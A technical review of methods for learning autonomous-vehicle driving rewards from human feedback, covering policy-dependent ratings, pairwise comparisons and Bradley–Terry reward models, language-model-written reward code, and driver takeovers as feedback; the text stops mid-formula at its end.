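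Another possibility is that people judge driving by comparing it with what they have just seen. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green ones. Each participant was told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog behaved the same way, avoiding the green squares but taking a longer route than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

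| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the first step in the third | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: avoided them by a longer route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: avoided them by the shortest route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised an action if the dog had behaved badly before, but punished the same action if its earlier behaviour had been alright or good. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback*, because the rating depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the action. They did not find that participants compared the action precisely with earlier behaviour. If participants had scored only the change, the formerly good dog should have received the harshest ratings, but its ratings did not differ significantly from the alright dog's.

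MacGlashan and colleagues propose a mathematical model of such feedback. Reinforcement learning has a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the agent's expected total reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, and V is its expected total reward if it follows π from the start. Suppose that swerving around a pedestrian is worth 2 points in the long run, slowing slightly is worth 5 and stopping smoothly is worth 8. Slowing slightly then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 for a car that nearly always swerves, but 5 − 8 = −3 for a car that nearly always stops smoothly. As a car learns to stop smoothly nearly every time, the advantage of doing so approaches 0, so a person who gives feedback in this way will gradually stop praising it.

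If a program treats these ratings as fixed scores for actions, it gets contradictory data, because the same action scores 3 one day and −3 the next. It can also treat fading praise as evidence that good behaviour has become worthless. MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly. Positive feedback makes a recent action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. They report that an earlier method, which assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the policy, could unlearn a behaviour when the trainer stopped praising it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and again treats feedback as a relative judgement of recent behaviour.

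In the Warwick software, a neutral rating of 0 on all three aspects brings back the linear car, which participants had rated as unsafe at the start. If someone likes a smooth car at first, gets used to it and later rates it 0 on all three, the software discards it. This could help explain a plateau even if some cars were clearly better than the linear one.

The seventh trial may have had a similar effect. After meeting a human-driven car with a median rating of 1.67, a participant would probably find the next agent worse than before, and only three trials were left in the block. It is also unclear how the software chose the eighth car. If it used the most recent ratings, as Fox and Ludvig describe, it set the next agent's utility exponents from ratings of a human driver, who had none.

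This may not apply to the Warwick participants. The dog's trainers were trying to teach it, whereas the students were rating safety and did not know that their answers had any effect. Fatigue could also explain changes over time, since each student gave 150 safety ratings in at most half an hour. Fox and Ludvig do treat ratings as relative to each person's own baseline, so they look for improvement within participants instead of comparing scores between them. But if a person's baseline shifts with experience, even that comparison becomes unreliable.

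*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that feedback can reflect a person's beliefs about the dynamics as well as their preferences. In the Warwick simulator, the car can stop instantly from full speed. A participant who assumes that it needs room to brake may rate a late stop as unsafe, then rate the same stop higher after learning otherwise. The rating would improve even though neither the driving nor the participant's wish for safety had changed.

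### A search based on comparisons

In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) also looked for the driving style pedestrians prefer. (This is Charles Fox, not the Richard Fox of the Warwick study.) Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and walked across a space of about 6 by 3 metres while a simulated car approached from the right. After each encounter, they said whether they preferred it or the previous one, and the experimenter changed the car's settings accordingly.

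The car followed a strategy for a game called *sequential chicken* rather than learning from a reward. In the game, two players approach the same spot and repeatedly choose between a slow and a fast speed. Each loses a little for every turn of delay, and both lose much more if they collide. The car could slow down for a pedestrian but never stopped. Camara and colleagues argue that pedestrians would always take advantage of a car that was certain to yield, as some did with automated minibuses in a European trial.

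The experimenter could change the number of cells into which the game divided the space (eight choices from 3 to 40) and the time between the car's decisions (0.02, 0.5 or 1 second), giving 24 combinations. Camara and colleagues call their search manual gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent calculates which small change to the settings will improve a score, then makes that change. With no score to calculate, the experimenter normally moved one step along each scale, asked the participant to compare the results and judged where to go next, but could also try a larger jump on a hunch.

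| | Road, ordinary car | Park path, small vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 6 |
| Encounters | 130 | 88 |
| Lowest speed of the car | 15 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Encounters in which the pedestrian crossed | 12 (9%) | 30 (34%) |
| Average preferred settings | 16 cells, 0.34 s | 19 cells, 0.35 s |

The averages are close, and Camara and colleagues conclude that people wanted similar behaviour from both vehicles. That seems too strong for 15 sets of preferences, especially as some people took part in more than one experiment. The averages also hide large differences between participants. One preferred 3 cells and a decision every 0.02 seconds, while another preferred 25 cells and a decision every second. The average values, 16 cells and 0.34 seconds, were not among the options.

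Camara and colleagues also say that pedestrians behaved the same way in both settings, although pedestrians crossed almost four times as often in front of the small vehicle. The researchers attribute this difference to the small vehicle's lower minimum speed. They are probably right, but the vehicle, the surroundings and the minimum speed all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

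The advantage of this search over the Warwick procedure is that participants compared two consecutive drives and the experimenter could go back to the better one. It ends with settings that a particular person preferred. But the searches were slow and hard to steer because participants sometimes rejected settings they had already approved several times. They may have been judging each drive against the previous one, though boredom, chance or a different walk across the road could also explain the rejections. Participants did not do a final blind comparison of their preferred settings with the original ones.

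The two experiments also measured different things. Camara and colleagues asked which car behaved more naturally and realistically, and explicitly not which made it easier to cross, while the Warwick students rated safety. A car that does not stop may seem realistic and still feel unsafe.

Camara and colleagues used the same encounters to estimate how pedestrians weighed a collision against lost time. Their best estimate put the penalty for a crash at 330 and the value of time at 0, though they acknowledge that the data could not distinguish 330 from an infinite penalty. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and Merat, 2019) reports an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people valued avoiding a collision about 8 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. These numbers describe how people walk, not how they would like a car to drive. Camara and colleagues found it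 confusing to estimate both from the same encounters, and planned to learn the car's settings from human drivers instead.

### Changing the driving style without feedback

An engineer can change how a car treats pedestrians without asking any of them. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, did this with a reward that includes the pedestrian's progress. Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to other people's welfare compared with their own. Crosato and colleagues express it as an angle, φ, and calculate the reward as

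$$r = \cos\varphi \cdot r_{car} + \sin\varphi \cdot r_{p}$$

The car's part of the reward, r_car, includes a 100-point penalty for a collision, 40 points for reaching the goal and a 4-point deduction to discourage slow driving. The pedestrian's part, r_p, gives the car points while someone is crossing in front of it, in proportion to how fast they are walking towards the other side. These points shrink towards zero as the car gets very close, so it gains little by stopping right beside the person.

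Crosato and colleagues trained cars with two learning algorithms at each of five angles from 0° to 80°. The angle sets how much weight the reward gives to the car's interests and to the pedestrian's. At 0° only the car's interests count. At 40° the weights are about 0.77 for the car and 0.64 for the pedestrian, and at 80° they are 0.17 and 0.98. In one example, the car at 0° accelerated to keep the pedestrian from crossing, while the car at 80° slowed down early to let them go first. The average minimum distance to the pedestrian grew with the angle. All ten policies completed 1,000 test episodes with ordinary simulated pedestrians, and another 1,000 with pedestrians who ignored the car, without a collision.

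The formula puts the collision penalty in the car's part of the reward, so the penalty's effective size falls from 100 at 0° to about 17 at 80°. The most considerate car therefore has the smallest explicit penalty for hitting someone. This did no harm in these tests, presumably because a car that stops early is unlikely to hit anyone, but a developer who reused the reward elsewhere would need to check that the same holds there.

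At first, even cars trained at angles close to 90° drove aggressively, because the simulated pedestrians were so cautious that the cars never learned how much reward they could get by letting someone cross. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using reckless pedestrians who always crossed for the first half of training, then introducing the cautious ones. The choice of algorithm also affected the driving. According to *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), a doctoral thesis that develops this work, one algorithm produced cars that stopped 30% earlier and kept 1.5 metres further from pedestrians, while the other gave 20% smoother acceleration. These effects are another reason not to assume that a car's driving in the Warwick study reflects its exponents, especially when its training was incomplete.

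In *Automated Vehicle Behavior Design for Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues measured the effects of hand-set weights in more detail. Their car's controller, which did not use reinforcement learning, repeatedly predicted what the pedestrian would do over the next three seconds and chose the acceleration with the lowest total penalty for safety, performance and comfort. They ran 200 simulations for each of seven sets of weights, four of which appear below.

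| Weights (safety, performance, comfort) | Closest distance to a crossing pedestrian | Time to destination | Average jerk | Runs in which the car did not yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 7.34 m | 9.75 s | 0.08 m/s³ | 0% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 4.33 m | 7.46 s | 0.10 m/s³ | 5% |
| 0, 0.05, 0.95 | 5.20 m | 9.47 s | 0.04 m/s³ | 2% |
| Equal weights | 6.21 m | 8.91 s | 0.09 m/s³ | 0% |

With nearly all the weight on safety, the car stayed 3 metres further from pedestrians than it did with all the weight on performance, and it arrived 2.3 seconds later. Equal weights kept most of the extra distance but cut the delay by less than half. With all the weight on performance, the car hit the pedestrian in about 1% of runs, despite a separate rule against collisions, because it sometimes could not slow down fast enough.

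These simulations provide the measurements missing from the Warwick experiment, but they include no human judgements. They show that a different weighting makes a car keep 7 metres away instead of 4, but not whether a pedestrian would notice, or would prefer a car that simply got out of the way. Jayaraman and colleagues did base their simulated pedestrians on people's behaviour in virtual reality. Crosato and colleagues named a virtual-reality study with real participants as their next step, and the 2024 thesis describes an environment built for that purpose. The result it reports from that environment is a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk, with an average error of 0.17 metres.

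## How do comparisons and written comments become a driving reward?

Camara and colleagues acted on people's comparisons by hand, one encounter at a time. Training a car on such comparisons requires a reward for every drive, including drives nobody has watched. This reward usually comes from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose every drive has a strength, a positive number w, and the chance that someone picks drive A over drive B is A's share of the two strengths:

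$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}$$

A drive three times as strong as its rival then wins three times out of four. A return can be negative, so it can't serve as a strength directly, but exp R is positive whatever R is. Putting w = exp R gives the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[R(A) - R(B)]\right)}$$

If one car brakes early for a pedestrian and has a return of −2, and another brakes late and has a return of −3, the predicted chance that a person prefers the early braking is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050), or 0.73. A gap of 2 points would make it 0.88, and a gap of 3 would make it 0.95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 points to both returns doesn't change it. Many different rewards therefore fit the same choices equally well, which causes problems when a reward is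 used in a new setting.

In practice the choices are known and the returns are not, so the program works backwards. A neural network, the reward model, gives each step of a drive a reward, and the drive's return is the sum. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out this version for a car's ethical choices. The network starts with arbitrary rewards, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1 - y_i) \log P(B_i \succ A_i) \,\right]$$

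where y is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B. *RENEW* (2026), which uses the same model to repair a learned simulator's dynamics, also allows 0.5 for a tie.

With the returns of −2 and −3, a person who picks the early braking adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks the late braking adds 1.31. The more an answer contradicts the current prediction, the larger its effect on the gap between the returns. The first answer widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and the second narrows it with a strength of 0.73. These effects cancel when 73 people in 100 pick the early braking. If all 100 do, the gap keeps growing. One remedy is to add a penalty for large rewards and for sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) does.

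A split of 73 to 27 can arise in two ways. Everyone may lean towards early braking but sometimes answer the other way, or 73 people may always want early braking and 27 never want it. The model fits the same returns in both cases, and a car trained on them will brake early for everyone.

### Why researchers ask more than once

Christiano, Leike and colleagues built this kind of learning into a training cycle in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare short clips of the agent's behaviour, the program fits a reward model to their choices, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The retrained agent then supplies new clips for people to compare.

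The repetition matters because the reward model has been trained only on driving that people have seen. Suppose the first clips show cars passing pedestrians at distances of one to three metres, and people always choose the wider pass. The model may score a ten-metre pass even higher, and the car may learn to drive along the opposite pavement. In a second round, people see this and reject it, a correction that is missing from a study that stops after one round.

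Each comparison takes someone's time, so it helps to choose the pairs well. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original method trains several reward models at once and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If all the models predict the same choice, a person's answer probably won't add much information.

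In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the program itself construct the pairs. They note that people often can't demonstrate the driving they want, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, and struggle to say how much numerical reward it should get. Their program keeps track of all the rewards that fit the answers so far and looks for the question that will rule out the most.

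Suppose the only unknown is how many seconds of delay a passenger would accept for one extra metre of clearance, somewhere between 0 and 8. The program generates two drives, one of which gives an extra metre and takes 4 seconds longer. Either answer removes half the range. Ten such questions with reliable answers would narrow it to less than a hundredth of a second. Pairs drawn at random would often differ by far too much or too little to narrow the range. In a driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. They then ran a study with real users.

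### Cautious and aggressive lane changes

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a simple form of this approach to overtaking. They first trained a car in the SUMO traffic simulator on a hand-written reward, which added points for speed and deducted 10 points for a collision and 1 for each lane change. The car could move left or right, stay in its lane, accelerate or brake.

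They then collected 6,000 sets of clips of this car changing lanes. People who liked cautious driving and people who liked aggressive driving chose between clips, and could skip a pair if they had no preference. Wang and colleagues don't say how many people took part. They trained a separate reward model for each group, which avoids averaging the two preferences into a driving style that suits neither group.

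Their reward model is a classifier that labels a 5- or 8-second clip as preferred or not preferred. It isn't a Bradley–Terry model, though it also learns from choices between clips. The researchers then retrained the car with the classifier's output in place of the original reward. They froze most of the network and trained only the last two layers to preserve the car's basic driving skills.

In more than 85% of cases, aggressive labellers preferred lane changes that began less than 40 metres behind the car in front. Cautious labellers preferred a gap of more than 40 metres in more than 90% of cases. Wang and colleagues therefore used 40 metres as the dividing line when they tested each policy in 1,000 simulated runs.

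| Road | Aggressive car: lane changes within 40 m | Cautious car: lane changes beyond 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes each way, one parked vehicle | 49.1% more than the original car | 6.7% more than the original car |
| Faster road with moving traffic | 27.4% more | 35.5% more |

On the road with the parked vehicle, the cautious car also changed lanes earliest and the aggressive one latest. So the choices clearly changed the driving in the intended direction. But the test used a threshold taken from the labels, so it shows that the car learned what distinguished the two sets of labels. A hand-written rule about 40 metres might have reproduced that difference just as well. Nobody watched the retrained cars and said whether they preferred them.

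The learned reward also has a gap, because labellers tended to skip clips with abnormal lane changes or possible collisions, so the classifier saw few judgements about crashes. Skipping a pair is sensible when both clips are bad, but it gives the classifier no data showing that they were bad. The classifier then replaced the reward that contained the collision penalty. The frozen layers and a separate car-following rule may have kept the car safe, but Wang and colleagues do not report collision rates after retraining.

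### Tuning a planner's cost

Some cars, like the one Jayaraman and colleagues simulated, use a planner that repeatedly looks a short way ahead and picks the option with the lowest cost, instead of learning a policy from reward. This cost is a reward with the sign reversed. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost that adds up travel time and five weighted discomforts: acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthwise jerk, and sideways jerk. The passenger's choices between drives determine the weights, which shape how the car feels to ride in.

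The method is *preferential Bayesian optimisation*. The program keeps a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that gives every combination of weights an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that similar weights produce similar utilities, so one answer also provides information about settings that the passenger hasn't tried. In each round, the program:

1. looks for the pair of settings whose better member has the highest expected utility,
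2. drives the route once with each setting,
3. asks which drive was better and updates its estimates.

The link between utility and choice is almost the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, except that a bell curve replaces the exponentials:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{g(A) - g(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here g is the utility, σ is the amount of noise in the passenger's judgements, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With σ = 1, a utility gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 under Bradley–Terry.

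Theiner and colleagues found that tuning more than three weights this way took an impractical number of drives, some of them unpleasant for the passenger. Their remedy was to start with what is already known about human driving. They recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km test track in five styles, with instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly, and built a "virtual decision-maker" that selects settings resembling those laps. It compared settings on a grid of 3,125 combinations, which gives more than 4.8 million possible pairs. The researchers kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences and gave the program those comparisons as a starting point. They also gave these answers a larger σ, so that a passenger's own choices would outweigh them.

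However, the passenger who judged the driving was also simulated. The researchers built the virtual decision-maker from four of the five driving styles and the simulated passenger from the fifth. In one run, the ordinary method needed about 60 rounds, or 120 laps, to find a setting as good as the new method's best in round 1. Over five runs of each, the new method was consistently better.

Those 120 laps come to 288 km, so the saving would matter to a real passenger, though it would probably be smaller than with the simulated one. The simulated passenger always preferred the drive that better matched the recorded laps, while Camara and colleagues' participants sometimes rejected settings they had approved before. The simulated passenger also shared its track and its idea of good driving with the virtual decision-maker. A passenger who wants to be driven differently from how people drive themselves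 would give the program a harder problem.

### Correcting a reward with explanations

Wang and colleagues discarded the hand-written reward once they had a learned one. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) keep the hand-written reward and add what it lacks. Their method, ITERS, assumes that the designer can recognise bad driving but has written a reward that encourages it.

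After the agent has trained for a while, the program shows the user the 10 drives that score best on the current reward. This is a good way to expose loopholes, because a drive that exploits one will score well. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection by pointing to a feature, such as speed, pointing to an action, such as steering, or writing a simple rule, such as "more than this many changes of speed".

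The explanation lets the program turn one mark into many examples. It keeps the part the user objected to, randomises everything else and generates 10,000 variants. A neural network learns to predict how often the user has marked a given stretch of driving, and the agent's reward becomes

$$r = R_{env} + \lambda R_s$$

where R_env is the original reward, R_s is the network's prediction and λ sets its strength. Gajcin and colleagues describe R_s as a penalty that grows each time the user marks the same behaviour. A count of marks is positive, though, so their program must subtract it somewhere, or the agent would earn points for doing what the user disliked.

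ITERS was tested on a simulated four-lane motorway, with a reward for avoiding other vehicles and keeping a safe speed. The reward had no penalty for changing lanes, and cars trained on it changed lanes often. A simulated user marked every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes and gave the car's sideways position as the reason. After 50 rounds with λ, the strength of the learned penalty, set to 2, the car changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the correct reward. With λ at 0.5 or 1, it still changed lanes more often. A larger λ doesn't always work better. In a small grid puzzle, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because the penalty spread to good actions as well.

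The motorway task took an average of 123 marks, compared with 3 for the grid puzzle and 4 for a stock-keeping task. A real user would also have had to watch 500 drives, 10 per round, to find the stretches worth marking. Gajcin and colleagues compared ITERS only with agents trained on the faulty reward and on the correct one. They argue that no earlier method was a suitable comparison because none lets feedback contradict the given reward.

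All the feedback came from a simulated user following an exact rule, which a designer could have written directly into the reward. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a rule from consistent feedback. Real users will miss some cases and change their minds about others, but Gajcin and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

The explanations also create a risk. If only the sideways position matters, the program randomises the surrounding traffic, so the network learns to penalise quick lane changes whatever the other cars are doing. A car that swerves twice to avoid a crash and then returns to its lane would receive the same penalty as one that weaves for no reason.

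### Letting a language model rewrite the reward

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) did use real people. It has OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write complete reward functions as Python code, rather than fitting a reward model, and uses people's reactions to the resulting cars to choose which functions to keep.

The car drives through a neighbourhood in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator, with animals and other cars on the road. GPT-4 writes code for 16 reward functions, using a description of the task and a list of permitted quantities, such as speed, recent steering and distance from the centre of the road. The researchers train a car on each function. Raters then watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, choose the better driving and tick boxes for what was satisfactory and what needs work. A template turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4, so the "written comments"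 are answers chosen from a fixed list.

For the next generation, GPT-4 either changes one term of a successful reward or combines the best terms of two. In one example, raters approved of everything except the steering. Ignoring a scaling factor, the existing reward gave a bonus of exp(−s/0.1), where s measures how much the steering had varied over the last four actions. GPT-4 squared the ratio s/0.1. This raises the bonus for small corrections, from 0.61 to 0.78 at s = 0.05, and lowers it for jerky steering, from 0.14 to 0.02 at s = 0.2. Unlike the Warwick exponents, which also changed the shape of existing terms, this change responded to a stated complaint, and GPT-4 could have replaced the term altogether.

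The process ran for seven generations. In each, 10 raters judged 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. To rank the cars, Hazra and colleagues used Elo scores, which come from chess. Every car starts at 1500, and the expected result of a comparison is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

where σ is now a car's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model in other units: a gap of 174 Elo points corresponds to a gap of 1 in return, and so to a probability of 0.73. After each comparison, the winner gains 32 points times the probability that it would lose. Two cars with equal scores therefore gain and lose 16.

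The main comparison was with Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model keeps only the best reward from each round and modifies it. Hazra and colleagues ran both methods with human feedback and also with an automatic score ("Auto") for speed, road position and collisions. They also included a skilled human driver and an expert-designed reward whose weights were chosen by grid search. Raters who had not taken part in the training compared the best car from each.

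| Car | Elo score | Implied chance that a rater prefers REvolve's car |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | 48% |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | – |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 57% |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 61% |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 72% |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 74% |

This is stronger evidence than the Warwick experiment, because new raters judged the finished cars and the study included a version without human feedback. The feedback seems to have helped modestly, since raters would pick the REvolve car over its automatic counterpart only 57% of the time. On the automatic score, the two best rewards reached 0.84 and 0.81. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds, because each generation took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. The 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver is smaller than what a car gains from one win against an equally rated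 opponent, so we can't tell from the table whether raters preferred the human.

Hazra and colleagues argue that readable code is safer than a neural reward model. Their own best reward illustrates why, because a reader can find apparent mistakes in it within a few minutes, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The code sets a penalty of 100 for a collision and 10 for driving below 4.5 m/s, but its last line limits the total to between −1 and 1. A crash is therefore penalized no more in that step than driving too slowly, although it also ends the episode. The printed speed term also looks wrong, because it is worth 0.24 at the ideal speed and 1.76 outside the desired range of 9 to 10.5 m/s. If the code ran as printed, a car at 6 m/s would get the maximum reward however it steered. That seems inconsistent with the car's good results, so the printed version is probably missing a minus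 sign.

Their other argument, that a reward model would need vastly more data, is weaker because a reward model doesn't have to use video. The video classifier they cite was trained on 650,000 clips. Wang and colleagues' model takes speeds, accelerations and positions as input, and needed 6,000 sets of clips. Nayak and colleagues needed 350 comparisons.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reduces the human's work further. In this racing game, a language model writes the rewards, and a second model that can interpret video compares the trained drivers. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a ranking, and a person comments only on the top driver in each round. The person watches far fewer drivers this way, but never sees a driver they would have liked if the second model ranks it low.

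### Do reasons improve on bare choices?

Nayak and colleagues trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, a task close to driving but without traffic. People chose between two routes through the same terrain and ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter path. A reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The robot then trained on the ordinary task reward plus the learned one, with a weight λ of 0.1 or 0.2.

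Three annotators later compared the trained robots without knowing which was which. In the table, "smoothing" means the penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly.

| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal (λ = 0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators' preference (λ = 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
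| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons clearly helped a reward model that otherwise learned only from choices. But smoothing alone did at least as well with the annotators, and it requires no extra effort from them. Reasons may have helped mostly by keeping the network from overfitting to a small set of answers.

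The preference figures for choices only are close to 33.0% and 23.9%, the results of subtracting the average of the other three from 100%. This suggests that the annotators compared each of the other robots with the one trained on choices only. If so, the blind test shows which kind of learned reward people preferred, but not whether they preferred any of them to the task reward alone. A robot trained only on the task reward reached the goal 67.5% of the time, so adding a reward learned from choices only did not improve the rate of reaching the goal.

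### Ratings or comparisons?

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. A rating on the seven-point Warwick scale could provide up to 2.8 bits, and the three ratings after each encounter could together provide up to 8.4. A rating also requires watching only one drive.

Much of that advantage disappears if people use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater gives two cars −2 and −1, and a lenient one gives the same cars +1 and +2. They agree on which car is better, but if the strict rater sees only the better car and the lenient one sees only the worse, the worse car scores 2 points higher. Asking each rater to compare the two cars removes the problem, because a person's general strictness affects both cars equally.

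Raters' scales also shift over time. Hazra and colleagues note that raters who score early, clumsy cars would have to readjust as the cars improve, and MacGlashan and colleagues' dog trainers did judge the same action more harshly after seeing better behaviour. An old comparison between two cars, however, remains usable, and later cars can be added to the same ranking by comparing them with earlier ones. Experience can still affect comparisons, since people may change their minds about what matters.

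A comparison doesn't show whether either drive was acceptable, because one is still preferred even when both are dangerous. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) worked around this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*. Labellers saw five simulated versions of a traffic scene and picked the most realistic, which gave four comparisons from one answer. They could also reject all five, in which case the recorded real traffic counted as the winner. A similar option would have helped Wang and colleagues, whose labellers could only skip a pair of bad lane changes.

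Comparisons take more viewing time. If the videos run one after another, watching 20 of Hazra and colleagues' pairs takes 20 to 27 minutes, and comparing all 16 cars of a generation with each other would take 120 pairs. Ranking methods such as Elo need fewer. Comparing is even harder for a passenger in a moving car, who has to remember the first ride while judging the second, and traffic may have changed in between. A quick rating or a comment about the braking may be more practical there.

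The wording of the question matters as much as its form. Wang and colleagues asked which lane change suited the labeller's own style, and *The Ethical Decision Head* proposes asking which drive was more ethically appropriate. Cao and colleagues asked labellers to judge realism because they wanted convincing traffic for testing self-driving cars. A reward fitted to those judgements could favour following too closely, as many real drivers do, which is useful in the surrounding traffic but would be a fault in the car being tested.

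## Can takeovers, facial expressions or brain signals serve as feedback?

Researchers have used all three to improve agents in simulation, but they are harder to interpret than a rating. The evidence is strongest for takeovers, which also show what the person would have done instead. Facial expressions and brain signals are implicit feedback, meaning reactions that carry information but that the person did not intend as a judgement. They take no effort to give, but a program has to work out what caused the reaction and whether it was a good or bad sign.

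### What a takeover can mean

Drivers often take over when the car isn't about to do anything dangerous. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 17 people drove their daily commutes with a system that controls a car's speed, and noted why they took over. The most common reason was that they wanted the car's driving to better suit their taste, in conditions the system was designed to handle. They also took over because the car was leaving those conditions or had sensed something incorrectly.

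Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Matters* (2026) summarises a study of people driving with Super Cruise and Autopilot, two systems that steer and control speed. Drivers who took over by braking at normal motorway speed were usually preparing for an exit or a slow stretch ahead, rather than objecting to what the system had done. Drivers who took over by accelerating or swerving mostly did so because the system had done something unwanted behind a slow car, such as braking hard. A driver might also take over because a passenger looks frightened, in which case the takeover reflects the passenger's judgement.

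The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. Some systems stop steering whenever the driver steers. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes a study whose lead author suggests that drivers of these cars may be less willing to intervene because switching the system back on is a nuisance. If so, a program that treats every minute without a takeover as approval would overrate these systems.

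Even a justified takeover usually comes late, and the driver can overcorrect. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive speed limits. The driver later explained that they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly, which copying the four accelerations would not have achieved.

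Schwager and colleagues' program therefore adjusts the correction before using it. It first stretches the correction backwards along the road by half its length, up to three seconds' driving. A correction between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks would then start at 80 metres. The program then averages the result with the car's original speeds and smooths the speed curve. In a driving simulator, 43 people drove the same route several times while the program updated the speeds after each drive. They were significantly more satisfied with the adapted system than with the unadapted one, and they took over less often. The program changes the planned speed at particular places and doesn't learn a reward, so a correction on one bend has no effect on the next.

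RLIF, an earlier method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), turns takeovers into a reward by penalizing the agent at the moment a person steps in. Only the timing of the takeover affects the reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be good. But the agent learns to avoid every kind of takeover, so if a commuter always brakes by hand before their exit, the car is penalized each time, however well it has driven.

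### One takeover, many preferences

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, do without a reward and change the policy directly. Their method works as follows:

1. Once a second, the program predicts where the car will go if it keeps doing what it is doing, and draws the path on the screen.
2. If the path leads to trouble, the person takes over with a gamepad.
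3. At each step of the takeover, the program records that the person's action was better than the one the agent would have chosen. It records the same preference for the next four states on the agent's predicted path.
4. Training makes the person's action more likely in all these states.

If the agent is drifting towards a parked car and the person steers left, the program assumes that steering left would also have been better 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds further along the agent's path, when the car would have been closer. The agent therefore learns about dangerous positions that it never reached. At ten steps per second, a one-second takeover produces 50 preferences, five for each step.

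For each preference, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid s)\big)$$

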